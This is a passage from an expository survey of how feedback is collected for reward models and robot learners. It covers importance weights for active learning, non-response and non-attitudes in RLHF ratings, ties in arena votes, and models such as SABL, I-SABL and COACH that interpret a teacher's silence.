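N is the number of items in the pool, M is the total number of questions, m is this question's place in the sequence, and q is the probability that the system would pick this item at that step. At step m, N − m + 1 items are left. If the system picks evenly among them, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. An item the system was less likely to pick gets a larger weight. The fraction (N − M)/(N − m) shrinks the correction as M approaches N, because a system that asks about every item has no selection to correct. If the pool is much larger than the number of questions, the weight is close to 1/(N × q), which is the same ratio of target share to query share as in the example.

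A pool of three answers is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the reward model's errors on answers A, B and C are 6, 3 and 0, so its average error is 3. The system asks about two of them. It picks A first with probability 1/2, and B or C with probability 1/4 each, and then chooses between the remaining two in the same proportions. If it picks A and then B, A's weight is 5/6 and B's is 1, so the weighted average is (5/6 × 6 + 1 × 3)/2 = 4.

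| Order of questions | Chance | Plain average error | Weighted average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1/4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| A, C | 1/4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| B, A | 1/6 | 4.5 | 4 |
| B, C | 1/12 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| C, A | 1/6 | 3 | 2.25 |
| C, B | 1/12 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

If we multiply each result by its probability and add the products, we get 3.375 for the plain average and exactly 3 for the weighted one. None of the six weighted results is 3, because the weights remove the systematic error but not the random variation between draws.

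The method works only if every item has some chance of being picked. A system that always asks about its most uncertain case leaves every other case with no chance, and weighting can't make up for answers the system never collects. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random a small part of the time, or using the uncertainty scores to set each item's probability of being picked. With either approach, answers that were unlikely to be collected get large weights, so a few odd replies can move the whole estimate. For example, if a system chooses at random 5% of the time from a large pool, an answer that only the random choice could have reached gets a weight of about 20.

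Removing the bias does not always produce a better model. In the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, the weights improved a linear regression, which fits a single straight line and so cannot match every point closely, but slightly worsened a neural network with about 80,000 parameters trained to recognise handwritten digits. A flexible model like this network fits its training examples too closely, so its error on them is lower than its error on new cases. Active learning had offset this by picking unusually hard examples, which raise the measured error. The network got worse because the weights removed that offset.

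Reward models for chat assistants are large neural networks, so weighting their training data might also bring little benefit, although an image classifier of that size is weak evidence about them. But overfitting to the training data doesn't distort measurements of how well a finished model predicts people's judgements, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the weights for those measurements. They checked the 15 most-cited papers that built on a well-known method of active learning for images, and found that two mentioned the bias and none corrected it.

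### Who answers

The weights assume that every question gets an answer. If half of the satisfied users but only a quarter of the dissatisfied ones reply to the 1,000 queries about programming and routine work, the designers receive 210 approvals and 45 complaints about programming, and 190 approvals and 5 complaints about routine answers. Applying the same weights gives 450 approvals and 25 complaints, or 95% approval. This estimate is still five points too high, even though the weights fully correct for the designers' choice of questions.

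The response rate matters a good deal. If half of the people asked reply and 90% of those approve, true approval could be from 45% to 95%, depending on what the others think. In Karaman's study, the private survey had a response rate of about 2%. The comparison between asked and unasked guests is sound because the group chose at random whom to ask among people who had completed the survey. But those people may not resemble the other 98%, and the 4.41 stars used as the true average is the average rating among people willing to fill in a survey.

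The same fact may explain why about half of the asked guests agreed to post a review, a far higher share than most requests get. Karaman suggests the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who have just granted a small favour are more likely to grant a larger one. This effect won't necessarily help when a pop-up interrupts somebody's work.

Because the system records its questions, designers can check whether people reply less often on some topics, or ask a random sample of the silent users again. Paying labellers largely solves the problem of unanswered questions, but it also produces answers from people who have no opinion and would otherwise have said nothing.

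### What the question does to the answer

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no view on, sometimes to be cooperative and sometimes to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse asked the same people the same political questions months apart and found that many of the answers were close to random. He called such answers non-attitudes. In other cases people form a judgement on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For instance, they may choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality".

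Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for both effects in the data used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chat assistants, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges on a 100-point scale. In about a fifth of them, the ratings were at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same exchange three times, a "Hello" followed by a routine greeting, and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Of the 44 large disagreements about word-for-word identical exchanges, the researchers attributed 25 to non-attitudes and 14 to judgements formed on the spot. (That is a breakdown of the disagreements, so it doesn't mean that most ratings in PRISM are empty.)

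Wording affected the ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are. Across three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version. Three pairs is a small sample, but one would hope for the most stable opinions on questions of safety.

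If empty answers were random, they would blur the difference between good and bad behaviour without favouring either. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters judged requests about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half, and that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of the link between consistency and strictness could be arithmetic, since somebody who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The result does not show that the stricter raters are right, but it does mean that deciding whose answers to keep can change what a reward model learns about harm.

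Comparisons have a similar problem, because a labeller who sees no difference may still have to pick a winner. Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B. Fifty prefer A, 30 prefer B, and 20 have no view. The lead in the last column is the score difference that gives each share under the Bradley–Terry formula.

| What happens to the 20 people with no view | Share for A | A's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
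| Each counts as half a vote for A and half for B | 60% | 0.41 |
| The designers leave them out | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| They have to choose, and all pick A because it is on the left | 70% | 0.85 |

Showing the answers in random order would bring the last case back to roughly 60%, because half of these people would then see B on the left. The designers still couldn't tell that the 20 had no view.

People often don't pick a winner when they don't have to. On "arena" websites, visitors put a question to two unnamed language models and vote on the answers. Of the votes covered by *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". If the websites had required a winner, more than a third of the votes would have recorded preferences that the voters did not express. After accounting for changes in prompts, models and interface, the study attributes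 the rest of a rise in "both are bad" votes to voters' higher standards. If standards have risen, feedback that designers collected a year ago may already understate what people now expect.

The Bradley–Terry formula cannot represent a vote of "both are bad". It uses only the difference between two scores, so it predicts an even split for two equally excellent answers and for two equally useless ones. Counting these votes as ties therefore discards the information that both answers were bad, and a reward model could learn which of two bad answers is better without learning that people wanted neither.

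Ties are hard to interpret too. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that 11.4% of votes are ties for a typical pair of models on Chatbot Arena, and 21.1% when the models are closely matched. Leaving ties out therefore removes a larger share of votes where people find it hard to choose. Ties also depend on the question. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) used a language model to grade the difficulty and subjectivity of the questions in 3,000 arena comparisons. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, probably because both answers were correct.

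Voters declared ties less often than usual on the most subjective questions. The study suggests that this is because creative tasks provoke stronger reactions. A less reassuring explanation, consistent with Ghafouri and colleagues' argument, is that people readily make up a preference when there is no correct answer to check it against. Asking the same voters again a few weeks later would help to distinguish between these explanations.

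Labelling instructions can also restrict an option so much that few people will use it. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human preferences, include "Neither response is valid" but reserve it for cases where both responses are too bad for a choice to make sense. If both only need improvement, labellers should still state a preference. They also have to justify it in 10 to 50 words, which probably discourages careless choices, though people can often come up with a reason for a choice they made at random.

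None of these options lets a person say "I can't judge this". Somebody who can't check a piece of code may vote for a tie, pick the more confident answer or leave. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the distribution of answers shifts dramatically when surveys add "I don't know". They do not discuss the risk that people will choose this option to finish the task faster. If people do so more often on difficult items, those items will again be missing from the data.

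Even a person with a firm view has to interpret the question before answering it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compared two paths and only the wording of the question varied. The candidate wordings included "Which path shows better decision-making?" and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?". Someone could choose a path that takes a sensible detour but has not yet reached its goal when asked the first question, and reject it when asked the second. A reward model trained on both sets of answers as if they were replies to the same question will learn a mixture of the two criteria.

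### When the question comes

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, tested how the timing of questions affects the learner and the teacher. They had 24 people teach simple concepts to Simon, a robot with a humanoid upper body. To teach "house", for example, a person placed two paper shapes on a table and told Simon whether they formed a house, which meant a pink triangle above a square of any colour. There were 552 possible arrangements. Simon could ask a question by requesting that the person replace the top or bottom shape.

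Each person taught Simon in four sessions. In one session, Simon asked no questions. In another, it asked a question after every example. In a third, it asked only if the last example had taught it nothing new, or if more than 80% of the possible examples would no longer teach it anything. In the remaining session, it asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

When Simon asked no questions, only six of the 24 people taught it the exact concept. Simon learned significantly better when it asked questions, and the rule governing the questions made no significant difference. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone began with the session without questions. Each way of asking was also always paired with the same concept, so an easier concept could have contributed.

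People did care about the timing. Some felt bombarded when Simon asked at every turn, although one found it "really easy because I didn't have to think". When Simon followed its own conditions for asking, the questions struck some people as random. Two thirds preferred the version in which they invited the questions over this one. The main weakness of that version was that people sometimes forgot to invite them. AI agents that ask for permission before every step could easily make people feel bombarded too.

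People were free to ignore Simon's questions, but they answered a larger share of them when it asked at every turn, the opposite of what Cakmak and colleagues expected. Simon could change only one shape at a time, so it sometimes had to request an arrangement it could already classify before it could reach one it couldn't. This happened more often in the two sessions with fewer questions, and people noticed. Some tested Simon on the arrangement, saw that it answered correctly and declined to label it. Among the questions that would have taught Simon something, people did ignore more when it asked at every turn. How likely people were to answer a question therefore depended on how useful it looked as well as on how often Simon asked.

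Asking also affected the feedback people volunteered. People overestimated how much Simon had learned when it asked nothing, which could lead them to stop teaching too early. When it asked questions, they underestimated its progress and often kept teaching after it had mastered the concept.

The session in which the teacher invited questions mixes the two types of feedback, since the teacher chose the moment and Simon chose the item. The designers knew how Simon would choose an item, but they did not control when teachers would invite a question. If teachers invite questions mainly when a lesson is going badly, the answers will over-represent bad lessons.

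On eBay, praise arrived earlier than complaints. Asking for feedback on a fixed schedule avoids this difference. The hotel group Karaman studied sent 89% of its survey invitations exactly two days after checkout, so satisfied and dissatisfied guests heard from it at the same point. A scheduled survey still misses faults that people discover after they answer.

### What a designer can correct

For requested feedback, the probability that a particular answer enters the data is a product of three factors:

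P(system asks about the item) × P(person replies, given the item and their judgement) × P(person gives this answer, given their judgement and the question)

Designers control the first factor, and Farquhar and colleagues' weights correct for it. Designers have to record how likely the system was to choose each question at the time it asks, because the reward model changes with every update and a log of the questions alone may not be enough to work out that probability later.

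They can partly measure the third factor. Putting the answers in random order offsets any preference for the one on the left, and repeating items shows which judgements are unstable. Showing different wordings to randomly chosen groups reveals how much the wording matters, but not which wording is right. That depends on what the designers want the reward model to predict. If a person had no opinion before the question, there is no earlier judgement to recover.

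The second factor is again the response propensity, which designers can't learn from the query distribution. Karaman's figures suggest that a request can make this propensity much more even across opinions, at least among people who have already agreed to fill in a survey. For everyone else, designers need some evidence about the people who did not reply.

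## What does silence say about an action?

Suppose a person teaching a robot says nothing after 60% of its right actions and 20% of its wrong ones. Silence from this teacher is three times as likely after a right action, so it is evidence that the action was right. If the two figures were equal, whether at 60% or 95%, silence would be no evidence either way.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. It works with odds, which are another way of writing a probability (75% is 3 to 1):

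odds that the action was right, given silence = odds before the silence × P(silence | right) / P(silence | wrong)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Above one, silence is evidence of approval, and below one, it is evidence of disapproval.

Whether an action was probably right also depends on the odds before the silence. Suppose a robot gets nine actions in ten right, and its teacher is three times as likely to stay silent after a wrong action as after a right one. Silence is then evidence against an action, but it lowers the odds that the action was right only from 9:1 to 3:1, or from 90% to 75%, so the action was still probably right.

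### Teachers who praise and teachers who criticise

Many dog trainers give a treat when the dog does the right thing and do nothing when it doesn't, so a dog that gets no treat has probably made a mistake. If a trainer only scolds, silence probably means the dog did the right thing. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, turned this observation into a model of how people teach a computer program.

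In the model, the teacher first judges whether an action was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. A teacher who thinks the action was right either praises it or, with probability μ+, says nothing. A teacher who thinks it was wrong either criticises it or, with probability μ−, says nothing. The two μ values describe the person's teaching strategy. Silence can follow a right action in two ways: the teacher judged correctly and withheld praise, or misjudged it and withheld criticism. The same reasoning applies to wrong actions:

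P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

P(silence | wrong) = εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

The table uses a 5% error rate and assumes that the action was as likely to be right as wrong before the teacher could comment.

| Teacher | μ+ | μ− | Chance of silence after a right action | Chance of silence after a wrong action | Probability that the action was right, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
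| Mostly criticises | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Comments on nearly everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Praise and criticism don't have this ambiguity. Praise is (1 − ε)/ε = 19 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one, whatever the teacher's strategy, because μ+ cancels. It raises the probability that the action was right from 0.5 to 0.95. A learner can therefore interpret praise and criticism without knowing the teacher's habits, but it needs to know them to interpret silence. If a teacher always praises what seems right and never criticises, silence is exactly as informative as criticism would be.

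The model also assumes that the teacher saw the action. Suppose the teacher who mostly criticises misses 80% of the actions. Silence then follows right actions with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.86 = 0.972 and wrong ones with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.828. The probability that an action was right given silence falls from 0.86 to 0.54.

Collecting more silences can make up for this if the teacher's attention comes and goes independently from one action to the next. About eleven silences on the same action then give as much evidence as one silence from a teacher who is always watching. But suppose the teacher is either at home all afternoon or out all afternoon, with an 80% chance of being out. Eleven silences in a row then give a probability of only 0.51, less than a single silence gives. A teacher at home would probably have commented in that time, so the long silence mainly suggests that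 the teacher was out.

### Working out a teacher's habits

Loftin and colleagues built two learning programs on this model. The first, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), must be given the teacher's strategy in advance. In their main task, a virtual dog had to run towards a rat, which could appear at any of twelve points around a field. The dog could run up, down, left or right, so SABL starts by giving each direction a 25% chance of being right for each point. After every run, it multiplies each of the four chances for that point by the probability of the teacher's response if that direction were right, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

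Suppose the dog runs up and the teacher says nothing. If SABL assumes the teacher mostly praises, the chance that "up" is right falls from 25% to 5%, and the dog will try another direction next time. If it assumes the teacher mostly criticises, the chance rises to 67%, and the dog will run up again. If it assumes the teacher comments on nearly everything, silence leaves all four directions at 25%.

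A designer will rarely know the strategy, so the second program, I-SABL (inferring SABL), estimates it from cases where other feedback has already shown the right action. Suppose repeated praise has made it clear that the dog should run left when the rat comes from the left. The dog has faced this rat 20 times. It ran left ten times, and the teacher praised nine of those runs. It ran elsewhere ten times, and the teacher criticised one run and said nothing about the other nine. This teacher evidently praises most correct runs and seldom criticises wrong ones, so when the teacher says nothing about a run towards some other rat, I-SABL can treat the silence as evidence that the run was wrong.

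Early in training no case is completely settled, so I-SABL goes back and forth between the two unknowns. It guesses which actions are right, works out which strategies would fit the feedback under that guess, uses those strategies to revise the guess, and repeats until nothing changes. (This is a standard statistical procedure called expectation maximisation.) At each revision it picks, for each situation, the action with the highest value of

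α × (praises − criticisms) + β × silences

The weight α is positive as long as the teacher is right more often than wrong. The weight β is the logarithm of silence's likelihood ratio, averaged over all possible strategies, with strategies that fit the feedback better counting for more. β is negative for a teacher who mostly praises, positive for one who mostly criticises, and close to zero for one who treats right and wrong actions alike. For the first teacher in the table above, if the program were given the teacher's exact strategy, one silence would count about 60% as much as one criticism.

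I-SABL needs some praise or criticism, because a teacher who never speaks leaves every case unsettled. It also requires the teacher to behave the same way in settled and unsettled cases. A teacher may praise the easy cases and stay silent on the hard ones because they can't tell what was right. I-SABL would then count those silences as disapproval, when the teacher was only unsure.

### How people taught a virtual dog

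Loftin and colleagues ran this task online with volunteers and with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. A new rat appeared every two seconds, and the teacher could press a key to reward or punish the dog, or do nothing. They classified each training session by whether the teacher responded to more than half of the dog's right actions and to more than half of its wrong ones. The last column combines three of the Mechanical Turk studies.

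| Teaching strategy | Responds to most | Volunteers' sessions | Paid workers' sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | right and wrong actions | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | right actions only | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | wrong actions only | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | neither | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The volunteers were not typical. Some were students, but others came from a Facebook group about training dogs with rewards and from a Japanese dog forum. In the first of two volunteer studies, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. The paid workers received 25 cents, plus another 25 if their learner got at least 90% of cases right, which may have encouraged them to comment on everything. Their column leaves out sessions in which the learner got fewer than half of the cases right. Some paid workers trained a robot, a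 snake or an arrow instead of the dog, but this made no significant difference to how they taught.

Reading silence as approval is safest with punishment-focused teachers, but only 10 of these 746 sessions had such a teacher. However, everyone in these studies had agreed to teach and was watching the learner. Someone who comments on their household robot only when it annoys them may be much closer to the punishment-focused pattern.

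The categories are also coarse. A teacher who stays silent after 40% of the actions they think right and 10% of those they think wrong counts as balanced. Yet if the teacher misjudges 5% of actions, and right and wrong actions are equally likely beforehand, silence raises the probability that the action was right from 0.5 to 0.77.

Teachers also made mistakes. About 8.5% of the volunteers' explicit feedback was wrong, compared with about 3.4% in the paid study with dogs and robots. Some people pressed the wrong key or responded too late. These rates cover only praise and criticism, because nobody can see a misjudgement when the teacher stays silent.

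### Did reading silence help?

In the first volunteer study, Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two programs that score praise as +1 and punishment as −1 and prefer the action with the highest average. One resembles TAMER, a well-known method for learning from human rewards, and ignores actions that get no response. The other resembles Cobot, an earlier chat program, and scores silence as zero. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of its sessions, compared with 17% for the program that ignored silence and 19% for the one that scored it as zero.

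SABL can make use of silence, but it wasn't doing so here. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) reports that SABL ran with both μ values set to 0.1, and under that assumption silence changes nothing. Its advantage must have come from how it handled praise and punishment. For example, it counted only the last response to each action, so a teacher could correct a slip, while the other two programs added all the responses together. Averages also discard the amount of evidence, so an action with nine praises and one punishment averages 0.8, while an action praised once by mistake averages 1.

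Scoring silence as zero is not neutral either. *Learning Something from Nothing* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2014) points out that a program cannot know how to respond to a zero. Zero is better than −1, so perhaps the program should keep doing the same thing, but it is worse than +1, so perhaps the program should try something else.

The second volunteer study tested the use of silence directly by comparing SABL with I-SABL. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of its sessions, and SABL in 23%. Both needed about the same number of actions to get half or three quarters of the cases right, and I-SABL was faster only at learning the rest. This is to be expected, because I-SABL has to learn some cases before it can interpret silence in others.

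This result is good evidence that silence can help, but the study was small and the conditions were favourable. Only 26 people completed any training, only four participants had no experience of training dogs, and 59 of the 83 sessions were reward-focused throughout. Silence from reward-focused teachers is unusually informative, and a program that ignores it has little else to learn from. The same version of SABL did much better in the first study, where more of the teachers were balanced. I-SABL would probably have gained less among paid workers, most of whom were balanced.

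Loftin and colleagues used simulated teachers to test what happens when a program's assumptions about its teacher are wrong. They kept the values of ε, μ+ and μ− from the worked example. The learner moved around a 15-by-15 grid and had to identify which of 192 possible behaviours the teacher was teaching. The table gives the average number of steps it needed.

| Simulated teacher | Silence ignored | Silence taken as disapproval | Silence taken as approval | Strategy inferred |
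|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on nearly everything | 47 | 67 | 66 | 44 |
| Mostly praises | 153 | 65 | usually failed | 69 |
| Mostly criticises | 191 | usually failed | 51 | 76 |

Ignoring silence made learning two to four times slower with teachers who mostly praised or mostly criticised, but the program still learned the task. When it misinterpreted silence, it usually never learned the task, because each time the teacher ignored a mistake, the program became more confident that the action was right. A designer who doesn't know how people give feedback therefore has a good reason to ignore silence until there is enough evidence to infer their strategy. Inferring the strategy had little downside here, but these teachers followed exactly the model that the program assumed, which real people won't.

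A learner that knew its teacher's strategy also needed far fewer comments from teachers who mostly criticised (about 11) than from those who mostly praised (about 51). As the learner improved, it made fewer mistakes for the critics to point out, and it could correctly take their silence as confirmation.

### When "silence means good" works for another reason

Designers can tell people how a system will interpret their silence, since people can't be expected to know. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tried this with 26 people who watched videos of Pac-Man. After each move, they could press one key for "correct action" or another for "bad action". On average, they pressed neither for 30% of the moves.

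Everyone first judged two videos without any instructions about silence. Half the group then learned that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. They were to press "bad" whenever it could have done better and "correct" only when they were sure it had made the best move. The other half learned that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better, so they were to press "correct" for any reasonable move and "bad" only for serious mistakes. Both halves then judged mirror images of the earlier videos, so they evaluated the same moves without recognising them.

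A program then learned to play, using the game's points and the human judgements. It treated judgements as right 70% of the time, so one "correct" raised the probability that a move was good from 50% to 70%, and two raised it to 84%. The table shows its average score over 1,000 games on two boards. Winning earned 500 points and dying lost 500, while food and time changed the score by smaller amounts.

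| Source of the judgements | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| A simulated expert | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The human teachers did better than the simulated expert, probably because the expert judged moves by only one winning strategy and marked down those that belonged to any other. Telling people that silence would mean "good" made their judgements less useful, while telling them it would mean "bad" made almost no difference. However, the instructions also changed what the two keys meant. Someone who presses "correct" only for the best possible move gives less praise, which could explain the lower scores just as well as confusion about silence.

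Cederborg and colleagues also varied how the program treated silence. When people had given judgements without special instructions, the program learned better if it counted silence as "good" than if it counted silence as "bad". The same was true when people had been told that silence meant "bad".

Cederborg and colleagues also discarded the human judgements and labelled every move in the videos "good" in one test and "bad" in another. Labelling everything "good" worked significantly better. The videos showed the experimenters playing, and although they sometimes lost, they played far better than a program moving at random. Any label that encouraged the program to copy them would help, whatever the teachers had meant by their silence. The results therefore don't show that people naturally use silence to approve.

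Most of the moves that draw silence can be right even when silence is evidence of disapproval. Suppose that 80 of 100 moves are right, and that people stay silent after 20% of the right moves and 40% of the wrong ones. They are then silent about 16 right moves and 8 wrong ones. Silence is twice as likely after a wrong move, so it is evidence of disapproval. A learner that labels all 24 of these moves "good" misreads the people, but it is still correct about two thirds of them because most of the 100 moves were right.

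Measuring what silence adds requires comparing the moves that drew silence with all the moves shown, not with random play. In the example, this means comparing 67% with 80%. The same problem arises with any learner that already performs well. If 95% of a chat assistant's answers are good, treating silence as approval will be correct most of the time, even if dissatisfied users are quieter than satisfied ones.

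Cederborg and colleagues suggest interpreting silence differently for each teacher, since one person may stay silent about moves that are acceptable but not the best, and another about moves that are poor but not disastrous. Some teachers' silence may not be useful.

### When praise dries up

A teacher's silence can also change meaning during training. Cobot was a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, where it introduced people to each other, suggested topics and started word games. Users could reward or punish it whenever they liked. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* (2001) that over five months the program took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions.

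Most of these users gave little feedback, but one gave 594 responses. This user liked a word game called a roll call, and as Cobot learned to prefer it almost exclusively when choosing for that user, the user responded less and less. Average reward across all users also fell, which in most reinforcement learning would be a sign of failure. Isbell and colleagues explain that people saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot, or to punish the occasional mistake, once it behaved as they wished. A user may also fall silent out of boredom, since Isbell and colleagues warn that people in LambdaMOO valued novelty and grew tired of things they had once enjoyed.

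In Loftin and colleagues' model, both μ values rise as such a teacher loses interest in commenting, so each silence becomes weaker evidence about the action it follows. Other teachers change strategy. In the first dog-training study, teachers moved from a reward-focused strategy to a balanced one between the first and second halves of 10 of the 144 sessions. One participant described rewarding the dog's successes and tolerating its mistakes while it was new to the task, then punishing mistakes later. If such a teacher also stops praising successes, silence changes from a sign of disapproval to a sign of approval. I-SABL fits one strategy to the whole session, so it would average over the change.

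More recent work suggests that teachers put in less effort when they believe things are going well. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025), the share of people who increased their teaching effort fell over five rounds of positive feedback, from 54% to 29% in one group and from 47% to 27% in another.

This tapering is a problem for a program that scores silence as zero. If a teacher praises an action five times and then, still satisfied, watches it 45 times in silence, its average score falls from 1 to 0.1. An action that was tried once and praised by mistake would have an average of 1, so the program would rate it ten times higher.

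People also judge an action by comparing it with what the learner usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the worker. In the third round, every dog took the same acceptable but roundabout route. The workers rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, with "Do Nothing" at zero.

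| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same first step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step earned praise from people who had watched a bad dog and criticism from the others. Loftin and colleagues' model can't represent this, because it treats each action as simply right or wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

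advantage of an action = value of taking this action − value of what the learner would normally do

Suppose a dog can take a bad route worth 2, an acceptable one worth 5 or a good one worth 8. The acceptable route earns praise if the dog normally takes the bad one, because its advantage is then 3, and criticism if the dog normally takes the good one, because its advantage is then −3. If the dog normally takes the acceptable route, the advantage is zero and the teacher has no reason to comment. The teacher would also stay silent about the good route once the dog normally took it. On this account, silence means that the learner did what it usually does, which could be excellent or mediocre.

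The experiment supports only part of this account. The account predicts a rating near zero for dogs that had been acceptable all along, but those dogs got the lowest ratings. Perhaps the workers were disappointed that the dogs had not improved. The workers also had to respond to every step, so the study doesn't show when they would have chosen to say nothing.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a program called COACH on this idea. Praise makes an action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence leaves it unchanged, so a teacher can stop praising without undoing what was learned. They compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and they rewarded it once. The robot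 then drove off under TAMER, because the program treated the single reward as a lower score than the earlier burst. So even a program that ignores complete silence can mistake less frequent praise for a lower rating.

### Silence as one choice among several

The two μ values describe how often people stay silent without explaining why. Jeon and colleagues provide the beginnings of an explanation in their work on reward-rational choice, which treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The probability that a person chooses an option grows exponentially with its value to them:

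P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

Here β measures how reliably people choose the better option, and is unrelated to the β in I-SABL. Jeon and colleagues include doing nothing among the options for switching a robot off, but not for praise and criticism. There, a person must choose between +1, which stands for what the robot did, and −1, which stands for what the person had expected it to do. The model therefore allows for expectations, as MacGlashan and colleagues' results suggest it should, but doesn't cover a person who gives no response. Metz and colleagues take the same approach in their 2025 work on combining several types of feedback, where a person rating a clip must also choose a number from a range.

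Silence is easy to add if speaking has a cost. Let d be how much better an action was than the person expected, negative if it was worse. Suppose praising it is worth d minus the effort of praising, criticising it is worth −d minus the effort of criticising, and saying nothing is worth zero. With β = 1, the formula gives these chances of silence:

| Effort of praising and criticising | Much better than expected (d = 3) | As expected (d = 0) | Much worse than expected (d = −3) |
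|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for each | 27% | 79% | 27% |
| 4 to praise, 0 to criticise | 71% | 50% | 5% |
| 0 to praise, 4 to criticise | 5% | 50% | 71% |

The second and third rows match the behaviour of teachers who mostly criticise and teachers who mostly praise, so a teaching strategy may partly reflect how hard each kind of comment is to give. If so, the strategy could change with the interface or the social setting. In two of the Mechanical Turk studies, the dog cried out when a teacher punished it, which presumably made punishment less pleasant. About 24% of those sessions were reward-focused, compared with 8% to 15% when the dog made no sound. The difference fits this explanation but was not statistically significant.

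When praise and criticism take equal effort, silence mainly indicates that an action was unremarkable. It is evidence against a pleasant surprise and an unpleasant one equally. The eBay estimates partly fit this pattern, since mildly dissatisfied buyers hardly ever commented and very dissatisfied ones often did. A learner that can only label an action "right" or "wrong" can't record that somebody found it unremarkable.

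Jeon and colleagues also observe that when people can give several types of feedback, their choice of type is itself informative, and they call it the meta-choice. If somebody switches a robot off instead of correcting its movement, that suggests stopping it was the better remedy. By the same logic, a person who says nothing has passed up every available way of responding, and silence is more informative when those ways were easy to use.

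### Deciding in advance what silence means

Some recent systems don't have to infer a teaching strategy because their designers control when the teacher comments. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the teacher is a language model that, during training, comments only after attempts that fail an automatic check. The student can therefore treat it as a teacher who only criticises, taking any comment as a sign of failure and silence as a sign of success. These inferences are as accurate as the check.

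A designer who decides in advance what a human user's silence means is guessing. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) uses a language model to decide whether a user's next message expresses approval. The model's instructions count words such as "good" and "yes" as signs of positive feedback, along with cases where the user moves on to the next stage. That is reasonable for people who object whenever something goes wrong, but it counts anyone who has given up on getting a better answer as satisfied. Treating silence as disapproval is no safer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) warns against counting every uncopied answer as bad, since people often don't copy good answers.

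*From Action Labels to Sets* (2025), which concerns robots that learn from corrections, makes the weaker assumption that teachers correct an action only if it could have been better, and don't always correct it then. Silence always follows a good action and may follow a poor one, so it can never count against an action. It counts more in the action's favour the more often the teacher corrects poor actions. If an action is initially as likely to be good as poor, one silence raises the probability that it was good to 91% when the teacher corrects nine poor actions out of ten, but only to 53% when the teacher corrects one in ten.

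## Does not stepping in count as approval?

A person supervising a robot with a hand on the emergency stop is in a better position to object than most people who say nothing. They are watching, they can act at once, and they may have to clean up after a mistake they don't stop. Several methods for training robots therefore assume that whatever the supervisor lets the robot do is acceptable.

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) makes this assumption in its simplest form. It supposes that an expert considers some actions in each situation good enough. The expert leaves the robot alone while it keeps to these actions, even if the expert would act differently. As soon as the robot strays from them, the expert takes over, steers it back and returns control. Under this assumption, the expert never stays silent after a bad action, so a single silence proves that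 the action was good enough.

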